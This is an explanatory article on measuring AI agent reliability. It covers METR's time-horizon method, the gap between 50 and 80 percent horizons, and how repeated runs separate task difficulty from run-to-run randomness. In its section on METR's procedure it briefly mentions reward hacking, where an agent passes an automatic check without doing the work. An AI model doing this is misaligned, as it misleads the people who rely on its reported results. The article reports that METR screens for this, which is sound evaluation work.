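# Task Differences and Run-to-Run Randomness in AI Agent Reliability

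## Time horizons and the gap between 50 and 80 percent

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task. The agent typically works several times faster, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time experts take on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. An agent's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon, and the ratio between the two is the agent's reliability gap. For a leading agent of early 2026, that ratio was about ten. How to interpret the gap depends on whether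 the agent fails the same tasks every time or occasionally fails any task.

An agent here is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools such as a command line and returns the results to it. The agent works step by step until it finishes or uses up its budget. One attempt at one task is a run, which is scored as a success or a failure. A task is a self-contained piece of work with a success criterion that a program can check. It must also be a coherent whole. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand workers. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

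### How METR measures a horizon

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results. To measure a task's length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

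These choices affect the result. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, by one of the original paper's main authors, METR estimated that using the ordinary average makes times about 25 percent longer. METR also drops the attempts in which people failed, because they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the failures counted, and horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure.

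METR gives each agent six independent runs of each task, roughly a thousand runs per agent, and a program scores them. Software and human reviewers then look for reward hacking, where an agent passes the automatic check without doing the work, and re-score runs if necessary.

Each task now has a length and a share of successful runs. METR plots success against the logarithm of length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty, and fits one S-shaped logistic curve per agent:

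p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the predicted success rate, t is the task length, and h and b are estimated by the fit. When t equals h, p is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The slope b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80 percent horizon follows from the same two numbers. Setting p to 0.8 gives 1 + (t/h)^b = 1.25, so (t/h)^b = 1/4, and therefore

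t = h (1/4)^(1/b)

The reliability gap is h divided by this length, or 4^(1/b). The 50 percent horizon h cancels, so on this model the gap depends only on the slope b. A slope of 1 gives a fourfold gap. A tenfold gap means that 4^(1/b) = 10, so b = log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6.

For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and that slope, the curve predicts the following.

| Success rate | Task length |
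|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 hours |
| 50 percent | 10 hours |
| 80 percent | 1 hour |
| 90 percent | 16 minutes |
| 95 percent | 4.5 minutes |
| 99 percent | 17 seconds |

The formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. In this fit, difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A tenfold increase in time horizon is therefore much easier from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's author acknowledged in the January note that the two-parameter curve cannot fit its top and bottom separately, which leaves the 80 percent horizon sensitive to modelling choices.

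### Why there is no 99 percent horizon

Plenty of work needs more than 80 percent reliability. According to the same METR note, some tasks are worth automating only at 98 percent or above, because a failure is serious or hard to spot. METR publishes no horizon above 80 percent, partly because the tasks needed to measure one would be so short (see the bottom row of the table) that METR could hardly design them, let alone time people on them.

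The other obstacle is the number of tasks. METR estimates that the measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time would fail around three of them, barely enough to estimate its failure rate. The tasks would also have to be almost free of defects. If 2 percent of them were broken, no agent could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be measured as zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend as the 50 and 80 percent horizons, which have risen similarly, but it has not measured this.

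### The figures so far

In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes. The first is 5.5 times the second, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.8. The forum user tdo (2025) lists these horizons alongside those of earlier models in *tdko's Shortform*.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, reached about 12 hours at 50 percent and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 percent. The gap is about tenfold and the slope about 0.6. Part of the widening since GPT-5 may come from the tasks, because METR changed its suite in between. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour figure as 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally. METR gets such intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the set of tasks at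 random many times, refitting the curve each time and reporting the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

The interval is so wide because the suite was running out of hard tasks. With *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the larger suite was nearly saturated too. Agents succeeded at so many of the long tasks that few were left for measuring where their success rate falls. Since May 2026, METR has marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Analysis choices also matter more near the suite's upper limit. Fixing one statistical mistake, which METR describes in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

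METR released a longer task suite on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports the main result in the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate or uncertainty interval for the one-week figure. METR's headline figures have normally been 50 percent horizons. If this one is too, and the 50 percent horizon is still about ten times the 80 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon would be around four hours. The one-week figure is also imprecise because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, not timings of people doing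 the tasks.

The update also includes work that can't be scored automatically. In one task, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though they judged Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below it.

### A horizon belongs to a set of tasks

An agent's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for computer work that depends on reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's software tasks are also cleaner than ordinary software work, since a newcomer could start on them without knowing the project and a program can check whether the result is right. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks,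 and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

Companies' reports on their own work show how large the difference can be. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), covered where its coding agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) reports the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents finished 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

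The investor and author Ramez Naam turned such data into 80 percent horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a horizon of about nine minutes for Google, based on the company's published model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For OpenAI, Naam's central estimate is about 12 minutes, and Faisal quotes an adjusted figure of 16. These are Naam's derivations from the companies' data.

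Naam then compared the internal figures with METR's chart. Since METR has not measured every model, Naam extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores and got an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one. This benchmark figure looks too high. If METR's own update puts the 50 percent horizon at about 40 hours, that is only 1.5 times Naam's 80 percent horizon, a far smaller gap than any METR has measured. With an 80 percent horizon of four hours, the benchmark figure would still be some 15 to 27 times the internal ones, though this is a much smaller difference than Naam gives.

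The gap between 50 and 80 percent also seems to stay about the same when the tasks change. If a single curve runs through OpenAI's 46 percent at two to four hours and Naam's 80 percent at 12 to 16 minutes, its 50 percent horizon is a little over two hours, or 8 to 11 times its 80 percent horizon. This estimate is rough, since the two figures may not cover the same tasks and agents. But it suggests that moving from METR's suite to real work shifts the whole curve towards shorter tasks without making it much steeper.

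Impossible tasks lower the 80 percent horizon more than the 50 percent horizon. Most of METR's tasks have been completed by at least one person, but an employee may give an agent a task that nobody could do as stated, and critics have raised this objection to Naam's comparison. Suppose that one task in ten is impossible, whatever its length, and that the ten-hour agent in the table handles the rest as before. Its 50 percent horizon falls from ten hours to about seven, and its 80 percent horizon falls from an hour to 19 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons more than doubles, even though the agent's abilities haven't changed.

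In that example, all of the extra failures come from particular tasks, so running the agent again would not fix any of them. The ordinary gap might have the same source, or the agent might be erratic. An 80 percent horizon of one hour could mean that the agent fails every one-hour task one time in five, or that it always fails on one such task in five. METR's short answer is "somewhere in between". Which of the two is closer to the truth matters to anyone deciding whether to retry a failed task or give it to a person.

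## Two ways an agent can succeed half the time

Suppose a company has 90 tasks that would each take a person two hours. It gives them to an agent whose 50 percent horizon is two hours, and someone spends 15 minutes checking each result. About 45 are right. At least three quite different agents could have produced that score.

The random agent has an even chance of success on every task. The split agent always succeeds on 45 tasks and always fails on the other 45. The mixed agent always succeeds on 30, always fails on another 30, and has an even chance on the remaining 30. One pass through the list doesn't show which agent the company has, but a second pass would. The split agent would complete the same 45 tasks again. The random agent would also complete about 45, but only 22 or 23 would be repeats from the first pass. For the mixed agent, 37 or 38 would be repeats. Measuring this difference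 requires a way to divide up the variation in the results.

### Variation within tasks and between them

The per-task success probability, p, is the share of runs in which an agent would succeed if it repeated one task indefinitely under fixed conditions. Nobody can observe p directly. Even six successes in six runs don't show that p = 1, because a task with p = 0.9 produces that result 53 percent of the time.

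Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, model each result as two random draws. The first picks a task from a population of tasks, each with its own success probability p. The second is the run, which succeeds with probability p. In their example, p is 0.2 on three quarters of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so the agent's overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. An agent with p = 0.35 on every task would have the same rate. Task heterogeneity is the variation that comes from drawing the task, and run-to-run randomness is the variation from running it.

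To see how much task differences and run-to-run randomness each contribute to the variance in an agent's scores, score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let μ be the average score over all tasks and runs. The variance over all tasks and runs is then μ(1 − μ). For repeated runs of a single task that the agent completes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero if the agent always or never succeeds and largest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time.

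Now average p(1 − p) over all the tasks. The result is μ − E[p²], where E stands for the average over tasks. The variance of p between tasks is E[p²] − μ². Adding the two cancels E[p²] and leaves μ − μ², which is the total variance:

μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Statisticians call this the law of total variance. The left side, the total variance, depends only on the overall success rate, so it is 0.25 for every agent that succeeds half the time. These agents differ only in how that variance divides within and between tasks. It is all within tasks for the random agent and all between tasks for the split agent. For the mixed agent, p(1 − p) is 0.25 on a third of the tasks and zero on the rest, so the variance within tasks averages 0.083, leaving 0.167 between tasks.

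The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between tasks:

intraclass correlation = Var(p) / μ(1 − μ)

The share of variance due to task differences is 0 for the random agent, 1 for the split agent and 2/3 for the mixed agent. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it as (P − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)), where P is the probability that both runs succeed and μ is the average success rate. For the mixed agent, P is 1/3 from the tasks it always completes plus 1/3 × 1/4 from the uncertain ones, or 5/12, which again gives 2/3. Two runs per task are therefore enough to estimate this share, if there are plenty of tasks.

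Psychologists and medical researchers have long used this coefficient to check whether a test gives consistent scores. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed using it for agents, calling values of 0.75 or more good reliability and values below 0.5 poor. These labels can mislead. An agent that succeeds in 99 percent of its runs on every task has an intraclass correlation of 0, because its failures are equally likely on every task. Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low value can also mean that the tasks differ little in difficulty.

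*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an outcome consistency score, which behaves differently from the intraclass correlation. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds on each task, and 0 if its chances are even on every task. The 99 percent agent scores 0.96. The two measures are equal for any agent that succeeds half the time overall. At other success rates, outcome consistency better shows how often a repeated run would turn out differently, and the intraclass correlation better shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

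The intraclass correlation also depends on which tasks are included. An agent might succeed in 90 percent of runs on every ten-minute task and 10 percent of runs on every twenty-hour task. Among tasks of either length, p is constant and the coefficient is 0. If someone pools equal numbers of both, Var(p) is 0.16 and the coefficient is 0.64, purely because of length. All 90 tasks in the company's list take two hours, which removes this effect. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) addresses a related problem. It measures the coefficient between configurations of an agent one task at a time, since pooling would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations. A reported coefficient is hard to interpret without a description of the groups.

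Finally, a small number of runs inflates the estimate unless the analyst subtracts the variance that chance alone would produce. If the random agent tries each task twice, it will by chance succeed twice on some tasks, once on others and never on the rest. These observed success rates have a variance of 0.125, although the true variance of p is zero. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula uses the observed rates without correction, so it would give the random agent an intraclass correlation of one third. The bias shrinks as runs accumulate, which may partly explain why one of their estimates fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64.

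### Success at least once, and success every time

Two other measures show how the split affects what a user would see over k independent runs of the same task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds. Researchers introduced it for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a program that works. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same request right every time.

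For one task, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For a set of tasks, each metric is the average of its per-task values. Putting the overall success rate of 0.5 into the formula instead gives a pass@2 of 0.75 for all three agents, which is right only for the random one.

| Agent | Intraclass correlation | Measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | pass@k | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
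| Random | 0 | pass^k | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Split | 1 | pass@k | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Split | 1 | pass^k | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 2/3 | pass@k | 0.50 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| Mixed | 2/3 | pass^k | 0.50 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that this pattern holds whenever p varies between tasks, with pass@k lower and pass^k higher than the simple formulas give from the overall success rate. This happens because the tasks an agent has just failed are harder on average than the rest, so its next run on them is less likely to succeed than its overall rate suggests. For example, 30 of the mixed agent's 45 expected failures are on tasks it can never do.

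At a given success rate, the intraclass correlation determines the result for two runs but not for many. Take an agent with p = 0.91 on half of its tasks and p = 0.09 on the other half. It has the same overall success rate (0.5), intraclass correlation (about 2/3) and pass@2 as the mixed agent. But its pass@10 is about 0.8, while the mixed agent's is 0.667, and with enough runs it would complete every task at least once. The difference arises because this agent has a small chance of success on its worst tasks, while the mixed agent has none. A modest number of runs can't show whether the chance is small or zero, since an agent with p = 0.1 on a task fails six times in a row more than half the time.

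Raising an agent's observed success rate to the power k tends to overestimate pass^k for k > 1, because it can count the same run more than once. If an agent succeeds in three of six runs, squaring its success rate gives a pass^2 estimate of 0.5² = 0.25. Counting only pairs of distinct runs gives 0.2, since both runs succeed in three of the 15 pairs. Over many sets of six runs on a task with p = 0.5, the average estimate is 0.25 from counting pairs, which is the true value, and 0.29 from squaring.

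Milletarì and Kundu used the two measures to study how further training affected an open model, Qwen-3.8-27B. The model's success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business settings, which had about 100 tasks apiece. The overall difference between the original and trained models was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20, but pass^k improved. Training had mostly raised p on tasks the model could already complete sometimes, and few tasks became solvable for the first time.

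### What counts as the same task

Every value of p assumes fixed conditions, and a change in what stays fixed can turn one kind of failure into the other.

Whether an outcome is random depends on what may change from run to run, and the clearest example is the random seed. A language model writes by drawing tokens (short pieces of text) one at a time from a set of probabilities, and the seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. If an engineer could fix the seed and everything else, every run of a task would be identical. Each task's success probability p would then be 0 or 1, and the random agent would become a split agent with an intraclass correlation of 1, although its abilities would not have changed. Retrying a task therefore helps the random agent only if the new run uses new random draws.

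Real agents are hard to make fully repeatable. Engineers often set the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable token each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks, both at zero and at the usual temperatures, and found that outcomes still varied at zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on how parallel processors divide up the work and on which other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and everything the agent does afterwards builds on different text. In the study, runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

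Setting the temperature to zero may also change how good the agent is. One model in that study succeeded in 31 percent of runs at its usual temperature and 20 percent at zero. Temperature is therefore one of the conditions that define p.

The wording of the instructions matters in a similar way. One of the 30 tasks that the mixed agent never completes might have ambiguous instructions that the agent always misreads, and with clearer wording it might succeed 60 percent of the time. Under the original wording, p is 0 and rerunning the agent won't help. If each run used one of the two wordings at random, p would be 0.3 and the task's failures would look like run-to-run randomness. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these effects by testing agents on identical instructions and, separately, on paraphrases and altered tool interfaces. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation,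 Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a separate source of variance. It counts a reworded prompt as the same item only if the task or scoring rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring mode all stay the same.

There is more disagreement about scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks an agent completes without raising its overall score. They estimated an 84 percent probability that individual tasks are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold than to the choice of model. This suggests that some consistent failures would disappear with a different scaffold. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) compared repeated runs and found that when one harness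 beat another on a task the first time, it did so again about as often as chance would predict. Some apparent fits between scaffold and task are therefore just luck. The data that Hardy and colleagues used rarely include repeated runs of the same model, scaffold and task, so they cannot fully separate real fits from lucky runs. When each scaffold has been run only once on a task, a success with one and a failure with the other is weak evidence that the scaffold made the difference.

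Yao and colleagues define a customer service task narrowly. In their benchmark, a second language model plays the customer by following a script. The script, the company's database and the correct final state of that database are the same in every run, and only the wording of the conversation varies. The researchers wrote each script so that only one outcome would be correct, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find scripts that were still ambiguous.

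In a real company, the details of a task vary by customer. Suppose an agent always handles refunds to a credit card correctly and never handles refunds to a gift card correctly, and 70 percent of refunds go to credit cards. If "process a refund" is one task, p is 0.7 and the failures look like run-to-run randomness. If the two kinds of refund are separate tasks, their success probabilities are 1 and 0, and all of the variation is task heterogeneity. Both descriptions are correct, but they suit different decisions. The 0.7 figure is good enough for forecasting next month's failures. To decide whether to retry a failed refund, the company has to treat that customer's request as the task, and a retry would be useless because the agent always fails on gift card refunds.

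Runs may also share conditions unintentionally. Zhao points out that runs launched together use the same infrastructure, so a server fault can make them all fail at once. Their outcomes then agree more often than the task alone would make them, and a temporary problem looks like a permanent inability. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this error, as long as the batches are independent of each other.

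"Two thirds of this agent's variation lies between tasks" is therefore incomplete without the model, scaffold, instructions, tools, temperature, budget and scoring rule, and a description of what was free to vary. For the company's three agents, these settings are the same in every run, and each run starts separately with a new seed.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Repeating tasks reveals the split, but it is a poor way to measure the overall success rate. Suppose that an evaluator draws M tasks from a large population and runs each one n times. The variance of the measured success rate is

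Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(Mn)

Extra runs shrink only the right-hand term. The left-hand term comes from having seen only M tasks, and no amount of repetition reduces it.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, in which each task's success probability p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The simulated agent succeeds in 48 percent of its 400 runs. Grouping the runs by task gives a standard error of 0.073 and a 95 percent interval of about 34 to 63 percent. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks wrongly gives a standard error of 0.025 and an interval of 43 to 53 percent. With p spread this way, the 400 runs carry about as much information as single runs of 55 different tasks. Unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks would still leave a standard error of about 0.065. METR's procedure of redrawing whole tasks when it computes its intervals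 accounts for this grouping.

Repeating each task improves the estimate more for some agents than for others. If the company treats its 90 tasks as a sample of all its two-hour work, one run of each gives a standard error of about 0.053 for any of the three agents. Six runs of each reduce it to 0.022 for the random agent but only to 0.045 for the mixed agent, and leave it unchanged for the split agent. If the company cares only about these 90 tasks, the left-hand term drops out, and it can measure the success rate as precisely as it likes by running each task enough times.

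For a fixed number of runs, Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using as many tasks as possible. In their example, the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, and running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Following this advice fully would mean running every task once, which gives the best estimate of the success rate but no information about the split between task differences and run-to-run randomness. Estimating both the success rate and the split requires many tasks with at least two runs of each.

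Adding tasks can improve a benchmark's reliability only so much. Hardy and colleagues measured how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models when the scaffold also affects the results. One web-browsing benchmark scored 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the score only to 0.153, because nearly all of the uncertainty came from having tested so few scaffolds.

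## Why the fitted curve cannot say which kind of failure it shows

Suppose the company's agents also work on shorter and longer tasks, and METR's curve fits their results with a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a slope of about 0.6. The curve then gives 80 percent success at 12 minutes and 20 percent at 20 hours. The random agent and the split agent can both produce this curve exactly.

For the random agent, every task of length t has the same success probability, which is the curve's value at t. It succeeds in 80 percent of its runs on any 12-minute task and 20 percent of its runs on any 20-hour task.

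For the split agent, tasks of the same length must differ in difficulty. Difficulty can be expressed as a time too: a task has a difficulty of ten hours if it is as hard for the agent as an average ten-hour task. The split agent always completes tasks with a difficulty below its horizon h, here two hours, and always fails the others. Now write

ln(difficulty) = ln(t) + u

where u is the task's deviation from the average for its length. The agent completes the task if u is less than ln(h/t). Suppose that u follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, centred on zero and with scale 1/b. Then the share of tasks of length t that the agent completes is

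1 / (1 + exp(−b ln(h/t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

This is METR's formula. The two agents have the same 50 percent horizon, 80 percent horizon and reliability gap at every length, however much data is collected.

The split agent's tenfold gap measures how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length. With a slope of 0.6, one two-hour task in five is at least as hard as an average 20-hour task, and one in five is no harder than an average 12-minute task. Among 12-minute tasks, one in five is harder than an average two-hour task, and the split agent fails exactly those. The random agent's tenfold gap instead measures how slowly its chance of success rises as tasks get shorter.

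If a third of the tasks at each length follow the random agent's rule and the rest follow the split agent's, the average success rate also matches the curve. At two hours, this blend is the mixed agent.

### What the fit does with repeated runs

METR runs each task about six times, so its data do contain the information that separates these agents. The fit discards it. In a March 2026 METR note, the statistician Alexander Barry, who works with the organisation, sets out the quantity that the fit maximises. Each task contributes

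w [s log(p) + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is the share of the agent's runs on that task that succeeded, p is the curve's prediction, and w is a weight that reduces the influence of large families of similar tasks. The prediction p depends only on length, so it is the same for all 90 of the company's two-hour tasks. Adding up their contributions with equal weights leaves only the total of the s values. With six runs per task, the split agent succeeds in 270 of 540 runs, six on each of 45 tasks. The random agent also succeeds in about 270, spread over nearly all of the tasks. The best-fitting curve is the same.

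METR's confidence interval would be wider for the split agent. But a suite with few hard tasks can also produce a wide interval, so the width doesn't show which kind of agent was tested.

Zhao shows that the repeated runs distinguish the two kinds of failure. At every length, the split agent's pass^2 equals its single-run success rate, while the random agent's pass^2 equals the square of its single-run success rate.

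| Task length | Success in one run, both agents | Two successes in two runs, random agent | Two successes in two runs, split agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 20% | 4% | 20% |

Zhao also proves that a curve with a slope below 1 is compatible with a constant, rising or falling hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far.

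### How scatter in difficulty flattens the curve

Real agents are presumably neither fully random nor fully split, so we can start with a fairly reliable agent and add scatter. Suppose that on tasks of average difficulty for their length, an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a steep slope of 2. Its 80 percent horizon on those tasks is then one hour, a gap of only twofold.

Now suppose a third of the tasks at each length are five times harder than average and a third are five times easier. The agent has a 14 percent chance of success on a one-hour task that is five times harder, the same as on an average five-hour task.

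| Difficulty for its length | 27-minute task | One-hour task | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times easier | 99.8% | 99% | 96% |
| Average | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Five times harder | 44% | 14% | 4% |
| All tasks of that length | 80% | 64% | 50% |

Among two-hour tasks, the easy and hard ones cancel out. Among one-hour tasks they don't, because the agent succeeds on 80 percent of its runs at average tasks, so easier tasks can add at most 20 points while harder ones can take away up to 80. The average over all one-hour tasks falls to 64 percent, and it reaches 80 percent only when tasks are as short as 27 minutes. The effect reverses for tasks longer than two hours. At four hours, the success rate rises from 20 percent on average tasks to 36 percent over all tasks, because easy tasks can now raise the rate more than hard ones can lower it.

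The curve is therefore flatter, because it is lower on the left, higher on the right and unchanged in the middle. A logistic curve through the 50 and 80 percent points now has a slope of 0.9, down from 2, and the reliability gap has grown from 2 to 4.5, even though the agent is no more erratic on any given task than before.

The slope depends on which tasks are chosen, because some sets of tasks vary more in difficulty than others. Zhao fitted the same kind of curve to GPT-5's runs on two versions of METR's suite. The slope fell from about 1.1 on the older version to about 0.8 on the newer one, while the gap rose from 3.5 to 5.7. Other conditions of the runs may have changed along with the tasks.

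### Errors in the human times

Some of the task lengths on METR's horizontal axis are guesses rather than measurements. According to Fithian, METR had no usable human times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the suite it used until this autumn, so an expert supplied the length. These guesses are concentrated among the long tasks. In February 2026, Barry estimated that roughly five of the 30 longest tasks had been timed.

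Barry's March note for METR estimated the errors in both timed and guessed task lengths. He measured the timing error by comparing successful attempts by different people at the same task, and the guessing error by using tasks that an expert had estimated before people were timed on them. About 80 percent of single timed attempts fell within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80 percent of guesses fell within a factor of four. Averaging several people's times reduces the timing error.

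These errors flatten the curve in much the same way as scatter in difficulty. If an expert estimates that a task takes 12 minutes and it takes 40, the agent will fail it more often than it would fail a true 12-minute task. Some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths, because the largest values in noisy measurements tend to be overestimates. Success on those tasks makes a strong agent's 50 percent horizon look longer than it is.

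So the fitted slope combines three sources of spread. If they are independent, their variances add, and approximately

(1.81/b)² = R² + D² + E²

R, D and E are the standard deviations of the run-to-run randomness, the scatter in difficulty and the error in the human times, all on the natural-log scale of time. The constant 1.81 is π/√3, which converts a logistic scale into a standard deviation. The fit gives the left side, which is about 9 for a slope of 0.6, but one equation can't determine R, D and E separately. The random agent has D = 0 and the split agent has R = 0.

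Barry estimates that the third term, E², is about 1.1 when the human time is a guess and 0.6 when it comes from a single timed attempt, so errors in the human times are too small to produce a tenfold gap by themselves. The rest of the gap has to come from the agent's randomness, the scatter in difficulty, or a curve of the wrong shape.

Barry also used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to estimate the horizons that error-free times would give. It adds noise to the data in steps, records how the result changes, and extends the trend back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon fell by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the 80 percent horizon rose by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The ratio between them fell from about ten to six, mostly because the 50 percent horizon came down. Barry considers these corrections very uncertain. For leading models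 in general, he thinks the 80 percent horizon should perhaps be 20 percent longer, but he could not rule out anything from no change to 50 percent longer.

If everyone METR timed were slow by the same factor, every task length would be too long by that factor. This systematic error would shift the whole curve sideways without changing its slope or the gap. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14 percent.

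This source of spread has probably grown in METR's November 2026 suite, which relies mainly on estimates.

### Failures on very short tasks

The logistic curve also predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fit penalises each failure by the logarithm of its predicted probability, so one failure where the curve predicted 99.9 percent success adds about as much to the total penalty as ten failures where it predicted 50 percent. The fit can reduce this penalty only by lowering its predictions for short tasks, and because the curve has only two parameters, this usually flattens all of it. A flatter curve has a shorter 80 percent horizon and, for an agent near the top of the suite's range, a longer 50 percent horizon.

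In a note for METR, Barry took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks that take a person under 15 minutes into a success. The altered agent is better than the real one at short tasks and identical at everything else, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, and the ratio between the two horizons fell from ten to a little over four. More than half of the model's reliability gap therefore came from its failures on these short tasks.

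Changes at the opposite end of the curve have a similar effect. METR pointed out in its January note that an agent that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve.

Barry then refitted the data with about ten alternatives. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5 percent, so that a rare failure on an easy task has little effect on the fit. He chose the cap after looking at research on human error, which found that people fail trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 percent of the time. Other alternatives used curves with thicker tails, minimised squared error, or drew a smooth line with no formula. For Opus 4.6, the alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Other models' horizons generally changed less.

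The simplest alternative, which gives every model the same slope and lets only the 50 percent horizon vary, best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Barry concluded that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. Models with the same slope also have the same reliability gap. By his figures, the gap for Opus 4.6 is about five under this fit, half the gap under the usual fit. So the apparent widening from 5.5 for GPT-5 to ten for Opus 4.6 may be weak evidence about how reliable the two models are.

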